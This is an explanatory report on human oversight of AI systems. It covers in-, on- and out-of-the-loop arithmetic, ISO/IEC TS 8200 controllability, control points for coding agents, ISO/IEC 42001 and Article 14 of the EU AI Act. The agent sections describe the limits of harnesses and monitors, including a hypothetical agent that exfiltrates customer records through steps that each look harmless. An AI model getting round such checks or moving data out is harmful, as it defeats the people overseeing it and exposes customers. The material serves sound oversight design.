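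If reviewing a file properly takes five minutes, the caseworker can check 84 cases in the remaining seven hours. Checking all 400 would take a little over 33 hours, or nearly five people's working day. A single caseworker who has to finish all 400 will read a few files and approve the rest without reading them. The caseworker is still in the loop by any of the definitions, because no payment is made without their approval, but for most claimants that approval is a formality.

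AESIA acknowledges that humans often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many. Yet for high-risk systems it usually recommends validating each action, even when the volume is high. In its example of a system that proposes aid for families, a public official examines the applications one by one, which is feasible only if the office employs enough officials.

An office could instead have the software select the difficult cases. If it flags one case in ten, the caseworker can spend five minutes on each of the 40 flagged files, which takes 200 minutes and leaves 220 for the other 360, or about 37 seconds each. This is probably a better use of the time, but the software now also decides which cases get a careful reading. Leslie and colleagues mention systems that sort immigration applications by their risk of fraud in order to set the level of human oversight. Unless somebody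 reviews that sorting, people are out of the loop for that decision. If the software fails to flag a difficult case, the mistake is hard to notice because nobody reads the file closely.

### A thirty-second veto

The arithmetic is different for a supervisor on the loop. Suppose a system blocks suspicious card payments. It proposes ten blocks a minute, and each takes effect after 30 seconds unless the supervisor vetoes it. The average number of pending actions is the rate multiplied by the waiting time:

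10 per minute × 0.5 minutes = 5 pending actions

A new proposal arrives every six seconds. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to judge each one, they can review only three of the ten that arrive each minute, and the other seven take effect unexamined.

A longer veto period doesn't solve this. With five minutes instead of 30 seconds, 50 actions would be pending at any time, and the supervisor would still have only six seconds for each. The extra time does help with short absences. Under the 30-second rule, a supervisor who leaves for two minutes misses the chance to veto the 15 blocks proposed in the first 90 seconds. Under the five-minute rule, all 15 would still be pending when the supervisor returned.

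If the same slow supervisor were in the loop, the system would carry out three blocks a minute, and the backlog would grow by seven a minute until somebody added staff. Overload therefore causes delay when people are in the loop and unreviewed actions when they are on it. Customers and managers complain about delay, but unreviewed actions may go unnoticed for months, so a company with people on the loop needs to count them. It could record how many proposals the supervisor opened, as well as how many the supervisor vetoed.

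Some tasks must be done too quickly for a person to veto them. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. They accept full automation there if engineers have assured its safety, but prefer human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure. A single grid may need several arrangements for human oversight at once, or have to switch between them. An operator who has a stop button but only milliseconds to press it is out of the loop for that action, although the button may still let them prevent later ones.

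People can still control fast systems by setting limits in advance. An insulin pump that recalculated the dose every five minutes would make 288 decisions a day, and no doctor could validate them all. But the doctor could set a maximum dose and a blood-sugar level at which the pump must stop and sound an alarm. This is close to what Sharma and Pursiainen mean by "in command". Protection then depends on which limits the doctor chooses and whether the pump can exceed them.

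### Agents: each step, each plan or nothing

The choice between keeping a human in, on or out of the loop is unusually flexible with AI agents, because they can generally pause for approval at any point. The taxi company whose agent repairs its booking app could have its engineers approve each step, each plan, or nothing.

Suppose a repair takes 90 steps, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test, and the agent makes 20 repairs a day. An engineer who approves each step makes 1,800 decisions a day, most of them trivial, which takes five hours at ten seconds each. If the engineer approves each plan instead, the 20 decisions take an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes each, and the engineer can think about whether the repair makes sense.

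However, approving a plan may not cover everything the agent does. The agent may have to depart from the plan when a test fails, and a step described as "reset the test data" may turn out to delete something that customers need. The engineer is in the loop for the plan, but is only on the loop for the steps, and only while watching them. For the approval to cover the steps, the company needs a mechanism that pauses the agent when it departs from the plan.

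Engineers who approve none of the agent's actions are still on the loop if they watch it work and can stop it. If they instead read the log the next morning, they are out of the loop for everything in it, however carefully they read, though they may keep a problem from recurring.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, as they stop approving each step but intervene when something seems wrong. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, where more goes wrong. For sessions without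 interruptions, the figures don't show whether the user was paying attention.

Agents can do useful work with nobody in or on the loop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, where human interaction was prohibited. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in open-source software, along with 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. They patched 11 of those 18. The average cost was about $152 per task. People were still in command in the sense that they chose the software, set the rules and decided what counted as a successful repair.

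Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give an action, rather than requiring a human everywhere: its consequences, whether it is reversible, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed it is to attackers. At the taxi company, changing the colour of a button isn't urgent, but the agent could do it unattended because the result is easy to check, the change has little exposure to attackers, and a mistake would be harmless and easy to undo. A change to the payment code has serious consequences, attracts attackers and may be impossible to reverse once money has moved. It can also wait an hour for an engineer. The criteria therefore support the company's existing arrangement, which requires approval only for payments.

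A company that finds human approval too slow may have another AI model approve the agent's actions instead. By the test of inaction, people are then out of the loop, even if the agent still waits for approval each time. Whether the model is a good substitute depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem measures this with a ratio that compares the reviewing model's miss rate on the agent's flaws with its miss rate on flaws from an independent source.

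Suppose the agent introduces a flaw in 10 of every 100 changes, and the reviewing model misses 20% of the flaws that engineers plant as a check. If the two models fail independently, 2 flawed changes in 100 should get through. But if both learned from similar code, the reviewer may miss 60% of the agent's own flaws. Then 6 in 100 get through, three times the number expected from the test with planted flaws.

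A human approver can have the same problem. Ghanem points out that people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. When approvers see the verdict therefore matters, as well as their position in the loop. Nurses provide a separate check if they examine the patient before seeing the software's category; otherwise, they may only be agreeing with it.

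## Controllability: the technical means of intervening

A person in or on the loop can intervene only if the system allows it. ISO/IEC call this property controllability and published a technical specification on it, TS 8200, in April 2024. TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 and uses "controller" for whoever or whatever intervenes.

### The two conditions

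In TS 8200, ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability:

- The system can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A driverless truck fails the condition about instructions if it sends live video to a control room but has no remote brake. If it has a remote brake but sends no video or other signals, it fails the condition about state, because the operator could stop it but would not know when to.

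Whether a system meets the condition about state depends on the controller. A monitoring program can use two hundred sensor readings a second, but a person cannot, so the same truck can be controllable by a program and not by a person.

"Control" also has a narrow meaning here. To control a system is to monitor its output, compare it with the expected output and correct any difference. ISO/IEC's older report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, defined control more broadly, as purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives. The newer definition assumes that somebody knows what output to expect. The expected output is easy to specify for a truck with a fixed route, but much harder for an AI agent that chooses its own method.

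### Safe, unsafe and out of control

A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation. A truck can have any speed and position, but its designers group these into a few states, such as driving, stopped and under remote control. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful to the business and last long enough for people to test it or act on it. Qualified people should be able to observe the state, for instance in a log, and the system should have defined operations for entering it.

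The definitions of safety are strict:

- A **safe state** neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control.
- An **unsafe state** is any other state, including one that is uncertain.
- An **out of control state** is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. Possible reasons include a lost connection, a defect, a shortage of resources and a security problem.

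The words "lead to" mean that a truck rolling towards a shelf is already in an unsafe state, although it has not hit anything.

The out of control state concerns only the system itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a wider notion, in which people have control at different levels and can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, if a truck stops responding to its operator, the warehouse manager may still be able to clear the hall.

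Whether a system is safe is also separate from whether it operates as specified. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI system wrongly predicts a credit risk and so blocks a loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. The example fits the definitions poorly, because a wrongly refused loan is surely an unwanted consequence for the applicant. A more convincing example is the opposite case, in which a truck follows its route exactly as specified but is unsafe because a worker is kneeling in the aisle.

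A system changes state when a controller instructs it to, when it meets a condition for changing on its own, or when an outside event forces the change. Designers need to know which conditions are sufficient and which are only necessary. Pressing the emergency button should be sufficient to stop a truck, whereas logging in is necessary for driving it remotely but does not set it in motion. If a change of state fails, the system may be able to return to its original state and try again. It cannot always undo its effects on its surroundings, and ISO/IEC advise particular care about this in manufacturing and materials processing.

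### Control points and the transfer of control

The rest of the basic vocabulary describes how a controller gets hold of a system.

| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | Example from a warehouse truck |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control | The brake, the steering, the motor and the forks |
| Span of control | The control points that serve a specific purpose | Brake, steering and motor, for moving the truck aside |
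| Engagement of control | A controller takes over a set of control points | A remote operator takes over the brake, steering and motor |
| Disengagement of control | A controller releases a set of control points | The truck's onboard controller releases them |
| Transfer of control | The controller changes | Control passes from the onboard controller to the operator |
| Cost of control | The resources spent on control, and its external effects | The operator's time, battery charge and a blocked aisle |

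The onboard controller in the table is a separate program from the AI that plans the route, because under TS 8200 an AI system does not control itself.

Transferring control is different from using it, since an operator who takes over the truck and presses nothing has control but has not used it. If the onboard controller releases the brake before the operator has engaged, nobody controls the truck, and if the operator engages first, the truck may receive conflicting commands. ISO/IEC allow engagement to include a confirmation, so one solution is for the onboard controller to keep the brake on until the operator confirms the takeover.

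ISO/IEC set no general time limit for a transfer of control, so the designer has to work out how long is reasonable. In the original project description, which the AI Standards Hub reproduces, ISO/IEC wrote that a transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. In the published introduction, a transfer "ideally" stays within such limits.

### A warehouse truck hands over control

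Imagine that a loose sheet of plastic wrap covers the scanner of a driverless truck, which will hit a rack 12 seconds later unless something stops it. The onboard controller takes 4 seconds to detect the fault and 1 second to alert a remote operator. The operator needs 10 seconds to understand the situation and 2 seconds to take over and give an instruction. These figures are assumptions, but the arithmetic is the same for any real system:

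4 + 1 + 10 + 2 = 17 seconds

The collision happens while the operator is still working out what is wrong. Even instant detection and an instant alert would save exactly 5 seconds, leaving no margin. Either the operator must understand the problem in less than half the time, or the truck must reach a safe state by itself.

The onboard controller can start braking as soon as it detects the fault. If the truck needs 3 seconds to stop, it is stationary after 7 seconds, with 5 to spare. The sequence is a small state machine, a model with a finite number of states and transitions between them.

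| Time after the fault | New state | Trigger | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Driving blind (unsafe) | Plastic wrap covers the scanner | Onboard controller |
| 4 s | Braking (unsafe until the truck stands still) | The onboard controller detects the fault | Onboard controller |
| 7 s | Stopped (safe) | The truck's speed reaches zero | Onboard controller |
| 17 s | Remote control (safe if the operator can see the aisle) | The operator confirms the takeover | Remote operator |
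| Later | Driving (safe) | A worker cleans the scanner and the operator releases control | Onboard controller |

With the automatic stop, the 17 seconds only delay pallets, whereas a truck that kept moving during that time might hit somebody. The delays can still be considerable. If 40 trucks each send six requests for help a day and each request takes two minutes, the requests fill an operator's eight-hour shift. Some requests will overlap, so some trucks will have to wait.

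Stopping isn't safe everywhere. A truck that stops in front of a fire exit may block people's escape, and one that stops on a ramp may roll back. The designer may therefore need several safe states and a rule for choosing between them.

Remote control also depends on the connection. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists three key requirements: a qualified human operator, two-way communication and monitoring information. If the radio fails after the truck has stopped, the truck can no longer receive remote instructions. On a literal reading of TS 8200, it is out of control, even though it is standing harmlessly in an aisle. A switch on the truck would solve this, because a worker could still use it to give the truck instructions.

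### Takeover times in driving research

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when the driver had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

In the warehouse, 7 seconds remain between the end of the alert and the collision. Someone with the study's median takeover time would just manage to intervene, even after reading, but the slowest would be far too late. A system designed around the median would therefore work in most tests but sometimes hit the rack.

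Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of about three seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when using a handheld device.

These times do not transfer directly to the warehouse. A driver can look up at the road, whereas a remote operator starts with a screen and may be dealing with another truck. The studies also mostly measure when drivers resume control, which can happen before they understand what is wrong. Ten seconds is a plausible assumption for how long a remote operator needs to understand the situation, but a warehouse should measure its own operators, including the slow ones.

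### Levels, learning systems and testing

TS 8200 also has subclauses on levels of controllability and on requirements for systems that continue learning during operation. The free text ends before both, so only their headings are public. In the official preview's table of contents, both subclauses start on page 21 and the next clause starts on page 22, so neither can be long.

Learning during operation can undermine controllability even if no control point changes. If the truck learned to drive twice as fast, it would reach the rack in 6 seconds instead of 12, and an automatic stop that takes 7 seconds would come too late. The braking distance would also be longer. The brake and the operator's buttons would be the same, but the original tests would no longer show that the truck can reach a safe state in time. A company using such a system therefore needs to limit what the system can learn,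 or repeat the tests when its behaviour changes.

The clause on testing covers both verification and validation. In TR 24028, ISO/IEC explain the difference: verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation that it meets the requirements of its intended use. The headings in TS 8200 add functional tests, non-functional tests and "retrospective validation", and two annexes give examples of how to document the results. In the warehouse, the testing might go like this:

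1. **Functional tests.** Engineers cover the scanner and check that the truck stops, that the alert arrives and that the truck obeys the operator.
2. **Non-functional tests.** They time each step, with a weak radio signal and with several trucks calling at once.
3. **Validation.** Real operators handle faults on an ordinary night shift, without knowing when to expect them.
4. **Retrospective validation.** The company compares the records of real incidents with the assumed times.

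Engineers should be careful not to infer too much from a successful test. If a truck stops correctly in all 100 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 240 faults a day across the warehouse, that rate would mean about seven failed stops a day.

### The controller may be another machine

Like the external agent in the ISO/IEC levels of automation, the controller need not be a person. ISO/IEC do not "presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling", and they note that the human figure in their diagram of a controller does not necessarily stand for a human.

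*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which people control a process through an automated controller, which may or may not contain AI. In the warehouse truck, for example, the onboard controller applies the brake before any person has reacted.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) instead describes "human controllability", under which people must be able to direct, oversee, intervene in and override an AI system, and must keep the final decision. Operators also need usable interfaces, awareness of the situation and enough authority. If only the onboard program could stop the truck, the truck would be controllable under TS 8200 but would not have human controllability.

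The ISO/IEC approach is reasonable because a person cannot always act in time. But the word "controllable" in a sales brochure could mislead a buyer who expects to be able to stop the machine. A warehouse that wants human control should use a purchase contract that requires the controller to be a person, names the control points and sets the maximum time for a takeover.

Controllability also differs from oversight. ISO/IEC call it "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", so a system can be controllable without any human overseeing it. For example, a truck with remote controls remains controllable when no operator is present.

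Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias (too much trust in automated outputs), and override or stop the system, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A control point gives overseers the means to override or stop the system, but somebody else has to provide their training, time and authority. ISO/IEC's draft standard 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, extends TS 8200 in this direction.

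### Related terms in other standards

TR 24028 does not define controllability. TS 8200 explains that the older report treats it as a property that helps to establish trust, and that developers can achieve it by giving an operator a way to take over from the AI system. TS 8200 says that both documents use the word in the same sense, but taking over is only one way of intervening. An operator can also intervene by lowering a truck's speed limit, for example, without taking over the driving.

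The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 distinguishes user controllability from intervenability. *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary of that standard, describes user controllability as the degree to which a user can adequately intervene in a system's operation, and intervenability as the degree to which an operator can intervene in a timely manner. User controllability belongs to "interaction capability", the group of qualities that concerns ease of use, and intervenability belongs to security.

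Separating intervenability from user controllability is useful because the truck can have one without the other. If a trained operator can stop it by radio within a second but it has no button for a worker in the aisle, intervenability is high and user controllability is low. A large red button and an unreliable radio would reverse this. ISO/IEC distinguish user controllability from controllability in TS 8200 on the grounds that ISO/IEC 25059 emphasises the interface, while TS 8200 is more about the functions behind it.

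Both terms seem likely to survive the current revision. The draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), keeps a subclause for each. National bodies finished voting on the draft in March 2026.

"Control" is more confusing in safety and risk management, where it has several meanings. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety, uses it for both the control of risk, meaning repeated assessment and reduction, and the control of equipment. Only the second sense matches TS 8200. In ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, control is an organisation's ability to influence or restrict sources of risk. A manager who reports that "the controls are in place" may therefore mean a training course and a monthly review, neither of which gives anyone a way to stop the system.

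Functional safety still matters for controllability because someone has to ensure that the stop function works. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that TR 5469 covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. For example, a simple circuit that cuts the motor when a bumper touches something is easier to test than the AI that steers. Reading TR 5469 together with TS 8200, they conclude that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and control can be transferred in time.

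Car engineers use "controllability" in another sense. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, they rate a hazard by its severity, exposure to it and its controllability. The controllability rating runs from C0 to C3, and a higher number means the hazard is harder to control.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps the human-centred rating for SAE Levels 0 to 2 and proposes a formula for higher levels of driving automation:

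C = min(3, T + Δ)

T is a class from 0 to 3 for transferability, which concerns the handover of control, and Δ is a penalty for poor predictability. With T = 1 and a penalty of 1, the rating is C2. With T = 3, the rating is C3 whatever the penalty, because C3 is the top of the scale. Worse transferability or predictability never improves the rating. The formula includes handovers in a car's safety assessment, but it gives a class rather than a time in seconds, so engineers still have to calculate whether a person can respond in time, as in the example of the warehouse operator who was too slow.

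### Control points for language-model agents

The state of a truck is fairly clear, but the internal state of a language model consists of a huge number of values that mean little to a person, so an agent built on one seems to fail the condition about state. However, ISO/IEC allow a system to represent its state through "observable characteristics" as well as internal parameters, so a log of the files an agent has opened and the commands it has run might be enough.

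But a log mainly shows what the agent has already done. ISO/IEC also recognise that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Since uncertain states count as unsafe, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that every state of an agent built on such a model is safe. It is more realistic to define a few states that people can recognise, such as "planning", "waiting for approval", "testing" and "stopped", and to control the transitions between them.

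Developers could place control points inside the model. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's software can access the model's intermediate states. A trained policy chooses whether the model continues through its layers, exits early or passes its work to another model. In preliminary tests on two pairs of models, this cut average response time by about 15% for one pair and 11% for the other, with similar accuracy.

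The prototype formally meets both conditions in TS 8200, because it supplies the states to a controller and follows the controller's instructions. However, the controller is the trained policy, and its purpose is speed. A person looking at the same intermediate states would probably not learn whether the agent was about to delete a customer's account. The experiment shows that control points inside a model are technically possible, but not that they help with safety.

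Most proposals put the control points in the software around the model, often called the harness. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the model may propose a command, but the harness turns it into an operation and enforces permissions, budgets and checks. A controller can therefore block a command without any information about the model's internal state.

For example, the taxi company from earlier sections could have its harness reject any command from its coding agent that deletes a database table. That would work even if nobody could understand the agent's reasons. It would work less well against steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together. A check that considered each command separately could let the agent copy some customer records for a test, compress the file and upload it to a public server.

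*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies how to pause an agent at such a point. The agent's software saves the current state, waits until a stated condition is met and then resumes where it stopped. In the paper's example, the pause holds back a high-impact tool call while the system re-evaluates the agent's authority. This is harder than it looks because the pause may require coordination with other parts of the system.

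The pause can also have a time limit, after which the agent resumes even if the condition is still unmet. The action then goes ahead without approval, as with the triage nurse's five-minute limit. A company that wants to require approval has to leave out the time limit or make the agent stop when it expires.

*AgentTether* (2026) uses a program as the controller. The program checks the agent after a tool runs but before the agent receives the result, and again after the agent writes text but before the system accepts it. If the agent seems to be drifting from its task, the program adds a correction to the tool's result or sends the agent a new message. At the tool checkpoint, it averages recent scores so that a single exploratory step does not trigger an intervention.

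This is a weaker form of control than a brake. The check happens after the tool has run, so a correction can influence the agent's next step but cannot prevent the one just taken. The correction is also only text, which the agent may misread or ignore, whereas blocking a command in the harness does not depend on the agent's co-operation. Whether corrections of this kind satisfy the condition that a system must "accept and execute" instructions depends on how reliably the agent follows them, which only testing can show.

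People also need control points, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists several for Anthropic's coding agent. A user can interrupt the agent with the Escape key, rewind it or clear its goal, and an administrator can disable the mode that bypasses permission requests. The handbook also recommends a human release gate, where a person decides whether to accept the agent's work.

These controls cover different effects. Interrupting an agent may not stop a program it has started on another computer, and rewinding the agent will not recall an email it has already sent. The taxi company should therefore test each control on the effects it cares about. For example, an engineer could have the agent start a harmless long-running task, interrupt the agent and check whether the task is still running.

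## Human oversight as a duty of organisations

Human oversight requires an organisation to assign people to use a system's control points and to make sure they can use them well. ISO and IEC mostly give advice on this, while the EU AI Act makes part of it law.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose 15 people to interview from 300 applications. A recruiter is free to change the list, but whether anyone has to check the ranking, and how thoroughly, depends on which documents the two companies must follow.

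### The draft guidance, ISO/IEC 42105

SC 42's working group on trustworthiness is responsible for ISO/IEC 42105, the draft International Standard on human oversight. ISO/IEC began the project on 21 August 2023, and committee members started voting on an early draft on 20 December 2024. The twelve-week ballot on the full draft ended on 16 February 2026, also the last day for public comments in Germany. The German, British and Serbian standards bodies still list the document as a draft.

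ISO/IEC have made little of the guidance public beyond its title and scope. It is for all types of organisation, including both the vendor and the employer, and it applies throughout a system's life cycle. Oversight therefore starts well before the recruiter sees a ranking. If the vendor designs a screen that shows only the top 15 applicants, the recruiter can't correct a mistake further down the list.

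The document has "guidance" in its title, so it will probably contain recommendations rather than requirements. If so, an employer could follow it but could not be certified against it.

### What the board should do

ISO/IEC 38507 (ISO/IEC, 2022) is for governing bodies, the people accountable for an organisation, such as a company's board of directors. It covers governance rather than technical design, and these bodies remain accountable for the use of AI. Extracts appear in *Establish, implement, and maintain human oversight over artificial intelligence systems*, an entry in Unified Compliance's commercial catalogue of compliance rules.

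According to these extracts, the board answers for what the organisation does with AI and should not shift the blame to the software. Its members should learn about AI's possibilities and risks. They should ensure that oversight arrangements suit the risks and that people adequately oversee AI while the organisation is using it. They should monitor the types of decision that automated systems make and direct managers to keep those systems within acceptable bounds.

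According to ISO/IEC, the level of a decision should match the authority of the person who makes it. Someone involved in oversight should be able to make a decision or know whom to ask for one, and should know whom to report back to. For example, the recruiter might have authority to move an applicant up the list but not to stop using the tool. If she notices that it ranks almost every applicant over 50 near the bottom, she needs to know which manager can suspend it, and that manager needs to know when to tell the board.

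The extracts also mention that using AI to monitor other AI systems can require extra monitoring or alerts. An employer might use a second program to look for unusual patterns in the rankings, but someone would still have to receive and act on its warnings.

All of this is advice, but it is useful because recruiters do not have the authority to make some decisions, such as whether the company should let software reject applicants.

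### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the text of ISO/IEC 42001, the certification standard for AI management systems, without changes. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Annex A lists 38 controls, meaning measures that modify a risk, and Annex B gives guidance on carrying them out.

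The phrase "human oversight" appears only in Annex B, in the guidance on seven of the 38 controls, and not in the requirements clauses or the controls themselves. The organisation "shall" consider that guidance when it decides how to treat its risks, but need not follow it. If it leaves out a control from Annex A, it must justify the omission in a statement of applicability, but it need not justify departing from the guidance in Annex B.

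Many of the general requirements nevertheless affect the people who do the overseeing.

| Question | Requirement or control | What the guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Top management must assign responsibilities for relevant roles | Human oversight is one area that can need a defined role |
| With what competence? | The organisation must ensure the competence of people whose work affects its AI performance, and keep evidence | Overseers should have training and understand the system's documentation and their own duties |
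| With what authority? | Top management must assign and communicate authority for relevant roles | Human reviewers can have authority to override the system's decisions |
| With what information? | A control on providing users with the necessary information | This can include how and when to override the system, its accuracy and its need for human oversight |
| With how much time? | The organisation must provide the resources that the management system needs | Nothing specific |
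| With what record? | A control on keeping event logs, at least while the system is in use | Logs can include the time of each use, the data, and outputs outside the intended range |

The lack of guidance on time matters because an employer can easily give a recruiter the duty of checking rankings without reducing her other work. The employer has to decide for itself how many minutes a proper check takes.

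The guidance on records also gives no example that covers what the overseer did. The employer could log every ranking and still have no evidence that anyone read one. To show that oversight took place, it would need to record who reviewed the list, which applications they opened, what they changed and why.

NIST, the US standards institute, has published a table that matches its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001. For the framework's item on roles and responsibilities in human oversight, the table lists six passages from the standard. Five are guidance from Annex B, and only the sixth, the clause on competence, is a requirement.

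An employer can still bind itself to human oversight under ISO/IEC 42001. If it decides that human review is necessary to treat a risk, it must carry out the review and monitor whether it works. It can also adopt the control on intended use, under which it must ensure that it uses a system in accordance with the accompanying documentation. If the vendor's instructions then call for a recruiter to check the ranking, an auditor can treat a missing check as a failure to conform, even if the standard alone would not require the check.

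### The claim about loop positions

Some guides to ISO/IEC 42001 link it to whether humans are "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Sprinto, which sells compliance software, says that the standard and "related guidance" distinguish these modes and that organisations must show in an audit which one they use.

The text of ISO/IEC 42001 does not support this. None of the three terms appears in the clauses or the annexes. The closest passage is the guidance on responsible use, where the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists forms of oversight. People can check outputs with the authority to override them, monitor the system's accuracy, report concerns, or consider whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. These activities don't correspond neatly to loop positions. Under the OECD definitions, someone who checks each ranking before it takes effect is in the loop,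 while someone who only studies monthly accuracy figures is out of it.

An employer may use terms such as "in the loop" in its own policy, but it must then audit itself against that policy, because internal audits cover the organisation's own requirements as well as those of the standard. Sprinto's advice to keep evidence of real interventions and training is sensible. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require employers to use the term, and labelling a recruiter "in the loop" does not in itself meet any of the standard's requirements.

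### How impact assessment leads to oversight

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. It must document the result and consider it when it assesses risks. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on when to carry out an assessment, what to document, and how to fit the work into risk management and the management system.

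The published scope of ISO/IEC 42005 does not mention human oversight. The connection is clearer in ISO/IEC 42001, whose guidance suggests that the assessment should document the role of people, including the "human oversight capabilities, processes and tools" available to avoid harm. It adds that the assessment can help to show whether a system needs oversight. For the employer, the process might go like this:

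1. The impact assessment finds that the tool may give low ranks to people who took time off work to care for children.
2. The risk assessment rates this as serious enough to need treatment.
3. The employer decides that a recruiter will read a sample of low-ranked applications before anyone sends out invitations.
4. Managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.
5. The employer checks whether the sample is catching errors, and revises the plan if it isn't.

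The employer has to deal with the risk, but human oversight is only one of several ways to do so at step 3. The employer could instead ask the vendor to remove employment gaps from the ranking, which might protect applicants better.

The employer should also reconsider the assessment when the system's use changes. The guidance lists a significant change in the level of automation as one possible trigger. If the employer later let the tool send rejection letters by itself, the employer would have good reason to repeat the assessment, even if the ranking software stayed the same.

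### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The tool in the example is high-risk because the Act's list includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the employer the "deployer". *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis in the Polish legal publication In Principle, explains that most of Article 14 is addressed to the provider.

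The provider must design the system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- **understand its capacities and limitations**, such as the fact that the vendor tested the tool only on office jobs;
- **monitor it and deal with anomalies**, such as a week in which no applicant from one college reaches the top 50;
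- **remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on the ranking;
- **interpret its output correctly**, for instance by knowing whether the gap between scores of 71 and 69 means anything;
- **disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use it;
- **intervene or stop the system.**

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the last ability as halting the system "in a safe state". A safe state is easy to picture for a machine that moves, but for a hiring tool it might mean that no rejection letters go out until someone has reviewed the ranking.

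Experts differ on how much the provider must build in. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German association of electrical engineers, states that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. In Principle's reading is closer to the text. It points out that this idea comes from the Act's preamble, where the words "where appropriate" qualify it, so lawmakers probably did not intend it for every high-risk system.

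### Measures for the vendor and the employer

Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the provider may need to do both. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use.

In the hiring example, the vendor could build a screen that shows all 300 applicants with the main reasons for each rank and lets the recruiter change the order. The vendor could also include a measure in the instructions, such as reading a random sample of the 285 applications outside the top 15.

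At four minutes each, reading all 285 applications takes 19 hours, while reading a sample of 20 takes 80 minutes. If the tool has ranked 30 of the 285 far too low, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The recruiter still has to recognise the mistake, and finding one doesn't identify the other 29, but it would give her a reason to stop and investigate.

The sample depends on both the vendor and the employer. If the vendor hides the applications below the top 15, the recruiter can't draw a sample. Even a well-designed screen is of little use if the employer gives her ten minutes for the whole list.

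### The two-person check

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match or base a decision on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have verified it separately.

The rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the protection depends heavily on how legislators use this exception.

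According to In Principle, this is the only case in which the Act expressly requires a particular model of oversight, with people in the loop. The vendor of the hiring tool must make effective oversight possible, but the Act does not prescribe a particular model of oversight for the recruiter.

### Whether the employer has a duty to oversee

No provision of the EU AI Act expressly requires a deployer to keep a high-risk system under human oversight. Article 26 does require the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *In Principle* calls the lack of an express duty "an essential defect" of the Act.

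An employer could argue that Article 26, read literally, governs only who oversees the system if the employer chooses to have any oversight. The article also refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources in implementing the provider's oversight measures. And the express two-person rule for biometric systems might suggest that human checks are optional elsewhere.

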